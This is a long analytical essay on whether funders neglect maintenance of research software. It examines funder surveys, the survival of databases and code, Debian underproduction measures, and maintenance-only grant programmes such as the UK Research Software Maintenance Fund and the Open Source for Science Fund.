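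Several answers contradict the view that funders only want new tools. One respondent's priority was to encourage the reuse and improvement of existing research software by funding it. Another wanted to support improvements to essential open-source tools in a particular field. But at least one respondent listed "funding new research software", and Jensen and Katz give no counts, so the paper doesn't show which priority was more common.

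The sample was also likely to produce encouraging answers. Jensen and Katz built their list largely from participants in the Research Software Alliance, an international group of organisations that consider research software important, and they acknowledge that the list probably over-represents funders who share this view. The respondents had some responsibility for software, whereas the staff and reviewers who award ordinary research grants, which also pay for a lot of software, may have quite different priorities.

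Readers also cannot check the priorities against budgets. Jensen and Katz did not ask how much each organisation spends on research software, because many funders do not track it. Two of the paper's reviewers approved the revised version, two approved it with reservations and one rejected it. The survey can reasonably be treated as a record of what a few well-disposed officials consider important, and as weak evidence about what their organisations do.

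The overview by Barker and Katz, written for the same alliance, comes closer to showing what funders do because they listed funding programmes instead of asking for opinions. Their short list of maintenance programmes includes some from NSF, the German Research Foundation and UK Research and Innovation, and all three funders also appear on the longer list of programmes for developing software. Both NSF entries are parts of the programme that the 2019 workshop discussed. An agency can therefore run a maintenance scheme and still put most of its money into new work.

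Barker and Katz blame the gap partly on an emphasis on novel results and partly on short funding cycles. Short cycles would hurt maintenance even if nobody at the funder cared about novelty. Barker and Katz also note that supercomputers typically receive full support for five to ten years, after which their owners retire them. Funders therefore do pay running costs for equipment with a known end date, and they may be reluctant to support software because it could need money indefinitely.

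### Why foundations rarely give long-term operating money

Surveys of software funding barely cover private foundations, but researchers have studied in some detail why foundations avoid a related kind of grant, multi-year general operating support. This is operating money that a foundation promises for at least two years, and it is the kind of grant best suited to maintaining a tool that has an organisation behind it.

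In *New Attitudes, Old Practices*, Buteau, Marotta and colleagues (2020) asked why American foundations give so little multiyear general operating support. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research organisation that advises foundations, published the study, and the Ford Foundation funded it. The researchers surveyed 168 chief executives and 105 programme officers at foundations giving at least $5 million a year, along with 212 nonprofit leaders, with response rates between 28% and 35%. They found no differences in age, size, region or type between foundations whose chief executives replied and those whose did not. They collected all the data before the COVID-19 pandemic.

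In the ten years before the pandemic, 57% of the grants in the center's records were multiyear and 21% were for general operations, but only 12.4% were both. The records cover foundations that had commissioned the center to survey their grantees, and these foundations probably care more than most about what grantees think.

Of the foundation chief executives, 63% favoured giving multi-year operating support to a larger share of grantees. Yet among foundations that already gave some, only 17% expected to give more the following year, and 81% expected no change. Buteau and colleagues had heard people blame trustees or programme officers, but their findings supported neither explanation. Programme officers favoured these grants even more than chief executives did, and few chief executives mentioned their board as an obstacle.

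Most chief executives whose foundations gave no multi-year operating support said that it did not fit their approach. One wrote that the foundation's resources were "for conducting the work", and another that the founder had not envisioned such grants. Ten leaders of community foundations, which raise money from many local donors, said they had too little money they could spend freely. Of the 109 foundations that gave this support or soon would, 21 had met barriers, and the barriers had little in common. Buteau and colleagues concluded that most leaders had not considered multi-year operating support important enough to change their grantmaking.

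The most common explanation among nonprofit leaders, given by 29%, was harsher. They said that foundations do not trust nonprofits and want to keep control. Neither group is a reliable source on this, because foundation leaders are unlikely to say it about themselves and nonprofit leaders can only guess at foundations' motives.

Novelty bias hardly appears in either group's reasons, and the study comes closest to it in answers about flexibility. Chief executives compared single-year and multi-year grants on about 20 criteria and rated single-year grants higher on only one, the foundation's flexibility to respond to emerging opportunities. Six of those who had met barriers also worried about being less able to respond to emerging needs. A foundation that keeps its money free for whatever comes up will tend to spend it on new things, even if its staff don't particularly value novelty. In 2006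 chief executives most often said that project grants were better for innovation, but by 2019 they most often rated project grants and operating support as equally good for it.

The study also found that 56% of the foundations that gave project grants sometimes or always limited how much a grantee could spend on overheads, with a median limit of 15%. If a university or charity counts the repair of shared tools as an overhead, it has to pay for repairs from the same limited budget as rent and accounting. A new tool would usually count as the project itself. These limits could therefore lead foundations to favour new tools even if they had never thought about software.

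Later surveys suggest that practice has changed since 2020, though they disagree about how much. According to GEO, the association whose 2025 survey found a jump in operating support, 87% of grantmakers now give some multi-year funding, up from 79% in 2017. GEO also reports that the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health funder, raised operating support from 0.3% of its grantmaking in 2016 to 21% in 2025. In the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Mounting Pressure* (2025), 42% of foundations reported making more unrestricted grants than before 2025, and 28% reported making more multi-year grants. Foundations were responding to sudden cuts in federal money, and 64% also made emergency grants, so some of these increases may be temporary.

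Multi-year operating support remains unusual. *From Belief to Practice* (Smith, 2026) describes a survey by Exponent Philanthropy, the association of foundations where Smith works. Of the participating foundations, 80% gave operating support for a single year and 32% gave it for several. The multi-year grants averaged nearly $68,000 across three years, compared with about $51,000 for a single-year grant. If the $68,000 is a total, it comes to less than $23,000 a year, which would not pay a software engineer's salary. Smith thinks habit is often the biggest obstacle, because foundations are used to annual budgets and find project grants more concrete.

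### What each side means by sustainability

Funders say they support software sustainability, while maintainers say they cannot get money for it. Both can be right, because the two groups often mean different things by "sustainability."

Respondents to the 2018 supercomputing poll also wrote their own definitions of sustainability. The definitions had longevity and adaptability in common, and many mentioned long-term maintenance and support. Others cited better programming standards or good documentation, and one respondent wrote that code nobody writes needs no maintenance. A funder could satisfy several of these definitions without paying anyone to fix bugs.

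Many of the funders in Jensen and Katz's survey seem to have had something like that in mind. Under sustainability they mentioned best practices, standard measures and reducing waste by reusing what exists, and their most common priority overall was training. Training helps with upkeep, since a tool with tests and documentation is cheaper to maintain, but funders would still have to pay for the hours that maintenance takes. Jensen and Katz deliberately focused on the non-financial side of sustainability, so some respondents may have said more about money than the paper reports.

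NSF and software maintainers disagree more sharply over what makes a project sustainable. Arora and colleagues list the criteria for judging proposals to NSF's software programme, which include how the project will sustain itself after the funding ends. NSF considers a project sustainable when it no longer needs NSF's money, while maintainers often mean that it has found a funder who will keep paying. By NSF's definition, an agency can promote sustainability by refusing to renew a grant. If nobody else then takes over the costs, the agency has only required applicants to include an optimistic plan in their proposals.

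Maintainers and funders also have different amounts of money in mind. A funder can create a maintenance programme, accurately describe it as a priority, and still leave most maintainers without funding. The number of applicants to maintenance-only calls is a better measure of how much demand such programmes leave unmet.

### The question missing from the surveys

Respondents in nearly all these surveys chose to take part, and most had a stake in the answer. Maintainers gain if funders believe upkeep is short of money, and funders look better if they say they care about it. Newer surveys have the same problem. For example, Scarlett, Curty and Gomez (2026), in *Survey responses from the 2025 UC OSPO Network open source survey*, also relied on people passing on the invitation to reach open-source contributors at the University of California.

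Several of the studies about research software also share an organiser. Daniel Katz, a research software specialist at the University of Illinois, moderated the 2018 panel, helped to lead the institute project for which Carver and colleagues ran their survey, and co-wrote both the funder survey and the overview of funding programmes. His work is careful and he often acknowledges its limits, but studies from the same network tend to reach similar people and start from similar assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected studies.

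Even an unbiased survey of maintainers could show that maintenance is short of money, but not that funders prefer new work. The comparison by Carver and colleagues comes closest to showing a preference, because their respondents rated money for upkeep as scarcer than money for new software. But it does not show whether funders rejected maintenance proposals or researchers seldom submitted them.

Funders did not have to choose between maintenance and new work in any of the surveys. A researcher could give programme officers short descriptions of an established tool that needs a maintainer and a promising new tool that would cost the same, then ask which they would fund and why. Some officers would give the answer they thought respectable, but this would still be more informative than asking whether they value sustainability, because it is easy to approve of upkeep when it doesn't mean giving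 up something else.

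## Records of what happens to tools after a grant ends

Several researchers have counted how many scientific databases and programs survive, so their findings don't depend on the opinions of people with a stake in the answer. They found that many tools disappear within about 15 years and that heavily used ones disappear less often. But few of these researchers knew when a tool's grant had ended, or how many people still used the tool when it disappeared.

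### Databases in biology

The longest records come from biology, where scientists began putting databases online in the early 1990s. Attwood, Agit and Ellis (2015), in *Longevity of biological databases*, tracked 326 public databases over 18 years. More than 60% died and another 14% stayed online as archives that nobody updated, so at most about a quarter were still maintained. Most of the survivors were important to the main purpose of the institution that ran them and had core funding from it. Attwood and colleagues warned researchers and funders to consider the risk to their data and money before creating databases outside such institutions.

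Steady funding may have kept the surviving databases running, but institutions also prefer to pay for databases they value, so some of the others might have failed even with core funding.

*25 Years of Molecular Biology Databases* (Imker, 2018) used a larger sample, the 1,727 databases described in the yearly database issues of *Nucleic Acids Research* from 1991 to 2016. Between December 2016 and February 2017, Imker tried the web addresses of the 1,714 that had ever been on the web. Availability fell by about 3.8 percentage points for each year since a database first appeared in the journal. Of the databases that first appeared between 1991 and 2001, 105 (39.5%) still worked. That share is close to what Attwood and colleagues found, though Imker tested each database only once and could have missed some that had moved to a new address.

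The journal selected databases it expected to last, and from 2009 its editors threatened to bar senior authors who neglected a database from publishing new ones there. Imker thinks the threat worked, because scientists lose the data behind ordinary papers much faster than these databases disappear. That comparison is weak, since a public database with users is very different from files on somebody's old computer. Still, the rule is an interesting way to encourage upkeep without a grant.

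About 104 new databases appeared in the journal each year from 2002 to 2016. Imker concluded that biologists can create databases much faster than they can sustain them. Imker suggests that the field may be able to support only about 100 old databases at a time, so older ones must drop out to make room, or that the number of long-lived databases may be slowly growing. A single round of tests cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

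Imker also found that databases with more citations, a rough measure of use, were more likely to survive. To compare databases of different ages fairly, Imker ranked each one's articles by citations against others in the same issue, then sorted the 1,356 databases that had appeared by 2012 into four groups. In the most cited group, 80% still worked, compared with 69% and 61% in the next two groups and 44% in the least cited.

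This pattern is roughly what healthy replacement would produce, since scientists seem to have kept what they used most. The Digital Curation Centre quotes Galperin, who co-wrote editorials for the journal's database issues, as suggesting that databases with useful content usually survive, even if they have to find a new funder or host. But some of the causation may run the other way, because a database that goes offline stops collecting citations.

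More worryingly, 38 of the 193 most cited databases had disappeared. Imker could not tell whether they had moved, outlived their usefulness or left a gap that hurt researchers. A simple count of surviving databases also includes some that had to change how they were funded. KEGG, a reference collection on genes and how they work together, was the second most cited database in the sample, yet it had to turn to subscriptions or donations, as did several other popular databases.

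Imker's data also suggest a reason funders might drop good databases even if they don't favor novelty. Citations take years to build, while a survey Imker cites found that over 90% of database providers had less than three years of secured funding. A funder who judges a database by its citations will often have to decide on renewal before those citations exist.

Outside biology, *Lost resources* (McKernan, 2026) describes a database of Shakespeare productions on film, television and radio, which Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council funded from 2005 to 2008. Its host, Learning on Screen, took it offline in April 2026 after a period without updates and has no plans to bring it back. The Internet Archive kept a copy of the front page but cannot preserve a working database. According to McKernan, no other audiovisual Shakespeare resource, online or in print, covered as much. Still,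 the database lasted almost 18 years after its grant ended, which is a good return on three years of funding. Whether more support was justified depends on how many scholars still used it.

### Research software

Ithaka S+R's *Sustaining Open Source Software in the Research Enterprise* (2026) repeats the common belief that many academic open-source projects are abandoned within their first few years. Whether the data support this depends heavily on which projects they include.

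*FAIR and Open Computer Science Research Software* (2019) reports a median lifespan of 15 days for computational science projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with five years for computer science projects. The 15-day figure is so low mostly because many researchers develop their code privately, upload it when they publish a paper, and then continue privately or stop.

*Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* gives a much more hopeful picture, based on 18,247 scientific projects. It counts a project as abandoned after six months without a commit (a recorded change to the code). Within a 15-year window, projects lasted an average of 6.44 years. Code written for one publication lasted 3.94 years, and infrastructure that serves many fields lasted 7.44. The risk of abandonment was about 8% lower for scientific projects than for other open-source projects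 of similar size and age.

But the study included only projects with more than 300 commits, at least three authors, and more than six months of continuous activity, and it excluded any whose last commit came before November 2018. These filters sensibly remove homework and one-off scripts, but they also remove most projects that failed early. The study therefore cannot show that Ithaka S+R is wrong about the first few years, although it does show that research software that gets past that stage does not die unusually fast.

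In the same data, projects whose description mentioned either funding or a paper had a 10% lower risk of abandonment, but the researchers did not separate the two, so the benefit may come from being well known rather than from funding. Projects with a core developer using a US government email address had a 14% lower risk, while those with one using a university address had an 8% higher risk. A plausible explanation for the university figure, from Coelho's (2024) *For long-term sustainable software in bioinformatics*, is that trainees on short grants write most of the code and then leave for other jobs. *Cycling on the Freeway* adds that when a grant ends, the researchers who remain have to get back to publishing papers. Both explanations fit the figures, but neither source tests them.

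Data that link activity to the end of a grant are much scarcer. In slides on grant-funded scientific software, Weber reports that 56% of a sample (n = 552) made a commit after the grant ended. The share that kept up regular maintenance was probably smaller, since a single commit was enough to count. When Weber asked about plans for the software, 249 of about 620 people gave use by others as a reason for planning to keep it going. The most common reason for having no plan was a lack of funding (122 people), but 87 people said that nobody would use the software and 85 said that they had no further research for it. So a good deal of software stopped for reasons that a maintenance grant would not have fixed.

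*Individual context-free online community health indicators* (2023) describes an attempt to follow open-source projects for a year. Ten projects had stable funding throughout and 19 had none. Funding stopped, restarted or began during the year for only eight, which is too few to tell what losing a grant does to a project.

Researchers can also learn about the effects of losing funding by studying the effects of receiving it. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) does this for Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which pays for work on widely used open-source software. Domenech Burin works for the agency that runs the fund. The study covers 12 code repositories from four projects, including curl and the scientific programming language Fortran. To estimate what would have happened without the money, Domenech Burin combined data from 62 similar repositories that the fund had not supported.

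Commits were about 144% higher than estimated without funding, and accepted changes were about 176% higher. The numbers of contributors and releases showed no significant effect. Closed issues (bug reports and requests that developers had dealt with) were more than double the estimate, but with so few repositories this could have been chance. New issues rose by about 249%, either because users became more engaged or because the backlog was growing. Domenech Burin treats the figures as indicating the direction of the effects, not their precise size.

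The results suggest that the money bought more work from existing developers and did not attract new ones. If so, I would expect much of the extra work to stop when the money does. The averages cannot confirm this, because they combine the time during each contract with any time after it ended.

### Measuring neglect in Debian

The loss of a tool may not matter, and a tool that technically survives may be badly neglected. Champion and Hill (2021), in *Underproduction*, looked for software that people rely on but nobody maintains well enough. They used data on 21,902 packages and 461,656 bug reports from Debian, a free operating system whose volunteers collect existing programs and adapt them into packages.

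They measured a package's importance by how many computers had it installed, using 201,484 machines whose owners had agreed to share this information. They measured quality by how quickly Debian's volunteers closed bug reports, allowing for how serious each bug was. Most packages had ten or fewer reports, so the statistical model pulled its estimates for these packages towards the Debian average. Champion and Hill then ranked every package on both measures, with 21,902 as the best rank, and calculated an underproduction score:

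U = ln(importance rank ÷ quality rank)

The score is zero when the two ranks match and positive when a package ranks higher for importance than for quality. For example, a package with an importance rank of 20,000 and a quality rank of 2,000 scores ln(10), or about 2.3. To allow for uncertainty, Champion and Hill flagged a package only if the whole 95% range of plausible scores was above zero. They flagged at least 4,327 packages, about a fifth of the total.

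To check the measure, they looked at how often someone other than the responsible maintainer had to update a package, which Debian's volunteers treat as a warning sign. Their model predicts about one such update for every 20 packages that score zero and one for every two packages that score 5. This supports the measure, although they acknowledge that a popular package with slow repairs would probably attract outside help anyway.

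The scores compare Debian packages only with each other, so the figure of a fifth does not mean that a fifth of Debian is in bad condition. Some packages would score badly even if volunteers maintained everything well, and if every package were in poor condition, the scores would not show it. Champion and Hill also counted a bug as closed when Debian's volunteers passed it on to the program's original developers, so the measure reflects the volunteers' work more than the developers'.

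The measure is also weak evidence about foundations. Twelve of the 30 worst packages belonged to desktop display systems, which few research funders would consider supporting. Champion and Hill attribute the mismatch to volunteers choosing their own tasks, which can leave important software neglected even when no foundation is involved.

In a follow-up, *Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software*, Champion and Hill (2024) asked which packages were most at risk. In their model with the most packages, each extra year in Debian was associated with about 15% higher odds of underproduction. This is consistent with neglect of old software, though old code may also be harder to maintain. More surprisingly, packages with more contributors were also at greater risk. Struggling packages may attract helpers, or work may suffer when many people share responsibility for it. Champion and Hill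 suggest that a package does best with one dedicated person who does not look after many other packages. If they are right, a funder might do more good by paying one maintainer reliably than by paying to recruit a larger group.

The Ford and Sloan grants for infrastructure research paid for related work on under-maintained software, according to the Community Data Science Collective's *The Introduction of Documentation in FLOSS Projects*.

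### Neglect or replacement

Tools could decay after their grants end because foundations neglect upkeep or because scientists regularly move to something better, and a count of dead tools is not enough to tell which is the cause.

The most useful missing fact is how many people used each tool just before maintenance stopped. If use had already been falling for years, replacement is a more likely explanation than neglect. The reverse is true if use held steady until the tool broke. The timing matters because a broken tool loses its users whatever the original cause.

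Researchers could already do part of this for software. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* includes 11,631 projects that had become inactive, and the underlying database records which projects use code from which others, and when. Researchers could count the inactive projects that active software still depends on, leave out finished tools that need no changes, and match the rest to the end dates of their grants.

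Even a dead tool with many users may not have warranted more funding. Champion and Hill point out that people keep using old software partly because switching is hard, so helping users move to a newer tool may sometimes do more good than repairing the old one.

To learn what funders preferred, someone would have to look at renewal applications as well as data on users, and compare tools that narrowly won renewal with tools that narrowly missed it. Domenech Burin wanted to make a similar comparison with projects that the Sovereign Tech Agency had shortlisted but could not afford, but those projects had not agreed to let researchers use their data. A foundation could compare renewal applications using its own files. It would also have to check what it funded instead of the tools it turned down, because some of them may have lost to other old tools, and others to new projects that did more good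 for the same money.

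## Grant programmes reserved for maintenance

When a funding call excludes new software, maintenance proposals compete only with each other, and maintainers have no reason to disguise repairs as new features. Such a call may also attract people who would never have applied for an ordinary grant.

The best-documented example is Britain's £5.8 million Research Software Maintenance Fund, which is funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes the country's research councils. The Institute for Research Software runs the fund and held both rounds so far under its former name, the Software Sustainability Institute.

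### How many people applied

Round 1 opened in April 2025 and offered large awards of up to £500,000 over two years and small awards of up to £150,000 over one year. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest that briefly outlined the software and the proposed work. The Institute for Research Software expected about 200 of these and planned to invite most of the applicants to submit a full application, but it received 360, of which 172 were for large awards.

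Reviewers scored each outline out of 720, mainly on whether it fitted the fund's rules. They checked, for example, that the software had a stable release and that British researchers outside the development team used it. The median score was 694, according to the institute, so the scores did little to separate good outlines from excellent ones. Staff invited the 140 applicants who scored above 700 to submit full applications, turned down 98, and held a lottery among the other 122 for the remaining 10 places. Of the 150 invited, 143 submitted a full application.

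Four panels then judged the full applications, with three reviewers scoring each one from 1 to 6. The institute reports that all 143 scored in the range it would consider fundable if the budget allowed. After discussion, the panels gave 64 applications a 5, 68 a 4 and 11 a 3. A 4 meant that the application "should be funded", so the panels thought 132 teams should get a grant. The institute had money for 13, which received just under £3 million between them.

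Round 2 of the Research Software Maintenance Fund, in early 2026, offered only small awards and allowed each project lead to submit one outline. To handle the number of outlines, the Institute for Research Software made applicants review about seven of each other's and warned that it would exclude anyone who missed the deadline. It received 229 outlines, invited 61 full applications and got 60. *Research Software Maintenance Fund awards funding to 19 projects in Round 2* (Aragon and Chue Hong, 2026) reports that the Institute had expected to make about 10 awards but made 19 because UKRI added money. The awards totalled about £2.73 million.

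| | Expressions of interest | Full applications | Awards | Awards per expression of interest | Awards per full application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, large awards | 172 | 69 | 4 | 2.3% | 5.8% |
| Round 1, small awards | 188 | 74 | 9 | 4.8% | 12.2% |
| Round 1, total | 360 | 143 | 13 | 3.6% | 9.1% |
| Round 2, small awards only | 229 | 60 | 19 | 8.3% | 31.7% |

An outline in Round 1 was about one-fifth as likely to lead to a grant as an average UKRI application in the same year. UKRI funded 19% of applications in 2025–26 and 21% the year before, both low by its past standards. In 2022–23, the six councils that serve universities funded 26% of bids to their open calls, according to Times Higher Education's *UK research council success rates fall as budgets tighten* (2023).

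But an outline takes much less work than a full proposal, so it attracts people who would not have written one. If UKRI's rates count only full proposals, as award rates usually do, the fairer figures for the maintenance fund are 9% in Round 1 and 32% in Round 2. The first is well below the UKRI average and the second well above it, mostly because the organisers ran the two rounds differently. In Round 1 they expected to make about 15 awards and aimed for a 10% success rate among full applications. They would have preferred 20%, but that would have meant rejecting anyone whose outline had lost more than one point. In Round 2 they rejected 73% of outlines, compared with 58% in Round 1, and then had money for more awards, so full applicants had much better odds.

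Outlines for small awards rose from 188 to 229, even though nobody could lead more than one in Round 2, so the drop in total outlines from 360 to 229 does not show that demand fell. Some of the increase probably came from teams that would have preferred a large award, and some from Round 1 applicants trying again. The combined total of 589 outlines therefore probably counts some projects twice.

### What the fund accepts as maintenance

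The fund excludes entirely new software but allows new work on existing software. Its Round 1 rules list plugins, better interfaces, porting and refactoring among the technical work it expected to support, alongside documentation, training, community events and governance. Applicants could also request salaries for developers, technical writers and community managers.

Reviewers of the outlines asked whether the proposed work was mainly maintenance. Marks for the planned activities varied more than marks for the software or the team, and some applicants lost points because much of their proposed work was novel development.

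At a webinar in May 2025, would-be applicants asked what counted as maintenance. The answers, published in the Software Sustainability Institute's *Questions submitted at the RSMF Round 1 Webinar* (2025), were generous. The fund would not pay for new features alone, but staff would consider features that reduced technical debt, improved users' experience or built a community. It would pay to maintain a data repository but not to create one. When someone proposed "a totally new code base" for a widely used prototype, staff replied that this counted as refactoring. Applicants could also propose redeveloping software that its developers had officially retired, if they explained why users should not switch to something else.

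Staff were stricter about time. They said that, unlike the Collaborative Computational Projects, which receive five-year grants, the fund was for "shorter one-off projects" that make software easier to maintain later. The rules state that the fund is not a continuing source of money, and they advise applicants that well-defined work is more likely to succeed if it reduces the effort of future maintenance. A team that promised to replace an awkward part of its code could point to a lasting reduction in maintenance, whereas a team that asked for a year's salary to answer users' questions and fix bugs would still be receiving both when the year ended.

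Some of the projects funded in Round 1 were plainly upkeep. According to the Software Sustainability Institute's *RSMF Round 1 Projects*, one team received £117,607 to remove an obsolete plotting library from an astronomy package and add tests. Another project received nearly £500,000 to train new contributors to R, the statistical language, and update the systems they work with. Other winners were closer to new development. The NeuroMatic team, for instance, is rebuilding its neuroscience tool, which runs inside the commercial program Igor Pro, as a free Python package with a graphical interface.

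Round 2 also mixes maintenance with new development. The Software Sustainability Institute's *RSMF Round 2 Projects* describes 19 awards, and about half of the descriptions begin with a new interface, support for different hardware or a rebuilt version. Only the description for MDAnalysis, a library for studying simulations of molecules, mentions keeping up with releases and dependencies. But maintenance and new development can overlap. The developers of an X-ray simulator are moving it from an old graphics standard to a modern one, which will make it faster but is also the kind of adaptation that keeps software working.

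A maintenance fund can exclude new tools and still favour applicants who promise visible change. That may be sensible for a fund that can pay only once. A repair that permanently halves the cost of upkeep is worth more than a year of routine work such as answering emails, provided that the repair works and somebody pays for the remaining upkeep. But if every maintenance scheme has this preference, nobody pays for the routine work.

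### How the scoring treats neglected software

The Round 1 panels gave a quarter of the marks each to impact, value, feasibility and quality. Impact covered the benefit to the software and its users, and feasibility covered the plan. Value meant wider benefits, such as spreading good practice or making contributors more diverse. A team that only wanted to clear a backlog of bugs would have had little to write under value.

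The "quality" criterion covered the team's ability and how well it already looked after its software. Staff told the webinar audience that software in good condition was likely to score better, because there was a better chance that someone could maintain it in future. That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid wasting money, but the packages that Champion and Hill flagged in Debian, which had many users and slow repairs, would probably score badly. A fund that scores this way will tend to improve well-run projects and may leave the most neglected ones as they are.

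This also makes it harder to tell whether the work would have been funded anyway, because well-run projects are the most likely to find money elsewhere. The R project lists Google and the software company Posit among its partners. The published descriptions don't show whether they would have paid for some of the work without the fund or joined only because public money was on offer.

Project leads also had to work at an eligible British research organisation. Freelancers and companies could take part but not lead. One person at the webinar complained that most open-source work happens outside such organisations, and staff agreed that they would have liked to pay individuals. They had not had time to set up a legal way to do so and hoped to try in a later call.

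Technical staff inside universities had difficulties too. The fund allowed them to lead projects, but many universities don't let people on fixed-term contracts lead a project that outlasts the contract. Research technical professionals led three of the 13 winning projects in Round 1, and one of them had to name an academic, who took no money, as the official lead. Their share barely changed in Round 2, when they led four of 19. The count of applications leaves out anyone who gave up because of these restrictions, so it underestimates demand from people who do maintenance.

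Applying also took a lot of time. After Round 1 the institute wrote that the time everyone had spent was "perhaps more than can be justified for the number of awards". If a full application took a team ten working days, which is only a guess, the 130 unsuccessful ones took about six years of full-time work, much of it by people who would otherwise have been maintaining software. Tougher selection in Round 2 reduced this waste, since only 41 teams wrote unsuccessful full applications.

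### Private money: from Essential Open Source Software to its successor

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, ran the largest private programme for existing research tools, Essential Open Source Software for Science. The programme paid out $58 million to more than 230 projects over six cycles. The rationale, as Better Scientific Software's *Essential Open Source Software for Science program* summarises it, was that investment often stops a few years into a tool's development, just as many people start to use it.

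The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Essential Open Source Software for Science* programme was never restricted to maintenance. The initiative describes support for "maintenance, growth, development, and community engagement". One grant in the sixth cycle, which Wellcome paid for, helps African scientists build AI extensions for the medical imaging program 3D Slicer. Like the British fund, the programme funded a wide range of work on established tools.

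The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's own evaluation, *Insights and Impact From Five Cycles of Essential Open Source Software*, covers 193 grants worth $51.8 million, an average of about $268,000 each. Every project asked for money for technical work. Mature projects also wanted better documentation and more contributors. Their maintainers typically felt able to handle the technical problems themselves, but wanted help with project management, recruiting contributors and making the project last.

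The initiative was assessing its own programme. It also chose the projects because biologists already relied on them, so the findings may not apply to a small tool with one developer. For mature tools, the findings suggest that paying only for bug fixes would miss much of what maintainers want. A project manager's salary is also hard to justify to a funder, because the work is neither new nor obviously part of the software.

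In May 2026 the people behind the programme launched a successor, the Open Source for Science Fund. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Open Source for Science Fund Launches to Power AI-Driven Discovery* (2026), it starts with $20 million from Wellcome and Biohub, a biomedical research organisation. Renaissance Philanthropy, the non-profit that hosts the fund, hopes other private, public and industry funders will join. The data science office of the US National Institutes of Health joined in October. The Open Source for Science Fund (2026) describes the office's role as helping to study which software needs support and talking to maintainers, and mentions no contribution to grants.

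The Open Source for Science Fund announced its first awards on 30 November 2026. Its *Meet Our Inaugural Cohort* (2026) reports 18 grants, worth $10.1 million over two years, from 423 letters of intent sent by teams in 33 countries. Eight of the grants, totalling $7.6 million, are for widely shared libraries or work across several projects, and the other ten are for discipline-specific tools. About 4% of the letters led to a grant, close to the rate in Round 1 of the British fund. The fund says it accepted about 10% of full applications, which implies that it received roughly 180.

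The two programmes are not independent, because Neil Chue Hong, who directs the British institute, sits on the new fund's scientific advisory board (Barclay 2026, *Announcing the Open Source for Science Fund*). But they drew on different applicants in different countries, so it is still informative that each received more than 350 first-stage applications for fewer than 20 grants.

The new fund puts far more weight on AI. Reviewers judged each proposal partly on its importance for AI-driven and data-heavy research. According to Research Connect's *Open Source for the Life Sciences (OS4LS)*, the call gave priority to work such as preparing data to train models or making tools usable by AI agents. One winning project, which aims to speed up a Python library for storing very large datasets, has "AI-Native Biology" in its title.

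Maintainers could still be presenting maintenance as something new, describing overdue repairs as preparation for AI because that is what the donors want to hear. The fund's director, Dario Taraborelli, offers a better justification in the description of his July session at the SciPy conference, *Funding Scientific Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026). He says that scientists increasingly reach these libraries through AI systems, so developers have to support uses they never planned for. If that is right, much of the work is adaptation to a changed environment, which is what maintenance mostly consists of. The winners include scikit-learn, Fiji and Galaxy, all long-established tools, so the fund is not favouring new projects. A tool that needs a maintainer but has no obvious connection with AI would have had a harder time winning a grant.

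The successor is also temporary. Renaissance Philanthropy says that it creates "time-bound" funds, and the first call committed half of the $20 million. Another call of the same size would exhaust the fund unless new donors contribute.

### Katz's doubts about maintenance-only grants

In March 2016 Daniel Katz, who later co-wrote the surveys of funders and funding programmes, heard people discuss recommending that agencies offer fairly small grants for maintaining software, with no new development allowed. He described his "very mixed feelings" about the idea in *Only Mostly Dead* (Katz, 2016).

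He thought small, regular payments would help software such as OpenSSL, and NTP, which keeps computers' clocks in agreement. He compared these payments to oiling a machine or filling potholes. He thought they would also reduce the world's reliance on unpaid labour, which he saw as an ethical problem.

Katz objected that very few scientific packages stay unchanged the way a road does. If the methods, the hardware or the users' requirements are changing, a package has to be continually redeveloped. Providing a little money for maintenance and none for development would then only delay its end. Katz wrote that it might be better to let the package die and start on a successor that meets the new requirements.

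If Katz is right, a funder who refuses to pay for pure maintenance is not necessarily biased towards novelty, since money spent on a successor may do more for the same users. His argument is strongest against the narrow kind of grant he had heard proposed, and much weaker against the British fund, which pays to port and restructure old software so that it can cope with new conditions. By his standards, that fund has a different weakness, because it pays a large sum once and he thought the few stable packages needed a small sum regularly.

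Such software can also last for many years. Of the 19 projects in Round 2, 12 support software first released in 2014 or earlier, according to the Software Sustainability Institute's *Announcing the 19 projects funded through the Research Software Maintenance Fund*. The oldest program in Round 1 dates from 1995. These programs are survivors, so they don't show that most software can last that long, and it is hard for a funder to tell which software will.

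Replacing software also costs money. One Round 2 grant pays for moving users of mapping tools from pandana, a package that nobody maintains any more, to its successor, pandarm. This fits Katz's view that some software should give way to something better. But even though pandarm already existed, completing the switch took a maintenance grant. If a funder pays only for the new package, scientists may keep using the unmaintained one.

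Katz asked when maintenance without development is a good idea. A reasonable answer is when users need the software to keep doing exactly what it does now, as with a file format library or a program that other programs depend on. For most analysis tools, a better grant would let the developers decide how to split their time between repairs and changes, rather than forbidding either.

### What oversubscription proves

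The institute's staff wrote after Round 1 that the heavy oversubscription "highlights just how necessary this type of initiative is", and Aragon and Chue Hong said much the same after Round 2. They run the fund and want more money for it, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the figures support part of what they say.

Grant programmes reserved for maintenance show that ordinary funders' records understate the demand for maintenance money. A funder that rarely receives good maintenance proposals cannot conclude that few people would write them. Funding every outline in Round 1 at the average size of the winning grants would have cost roughly £100 million, more than 30 times what the institute had to spend.

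Applying cost applicants almost nothing. UKRI pays 80% of the full cost of work at a British university, so a university that wins £150,000 has to find another £37,500, while the applicant only spends time applying. Most people with a useful tool would accept a free year of a programmer's time, even if they would never buy it out of a budget they could spend on something else.

Grants for new ideas are heavily oversubscribed too. UKRI also runs a scheme for interdisciplinary research that doesn't fit any one council. According to UKRI's *Generalised feedback on CRCRM Outline Stage applications* (2024), the first round drew an "overwhelming number of applications", too many to give each applicant feedback. UKRI limited how many bids each institution could make in the second round, and Bournemouth University was allowed five, according to its *UKRI cross research council responsive mode pilot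 scheme* (2024). If oversubscription is a reason to give maintenance more money, it is also a reason to give interdisciplinary research more.

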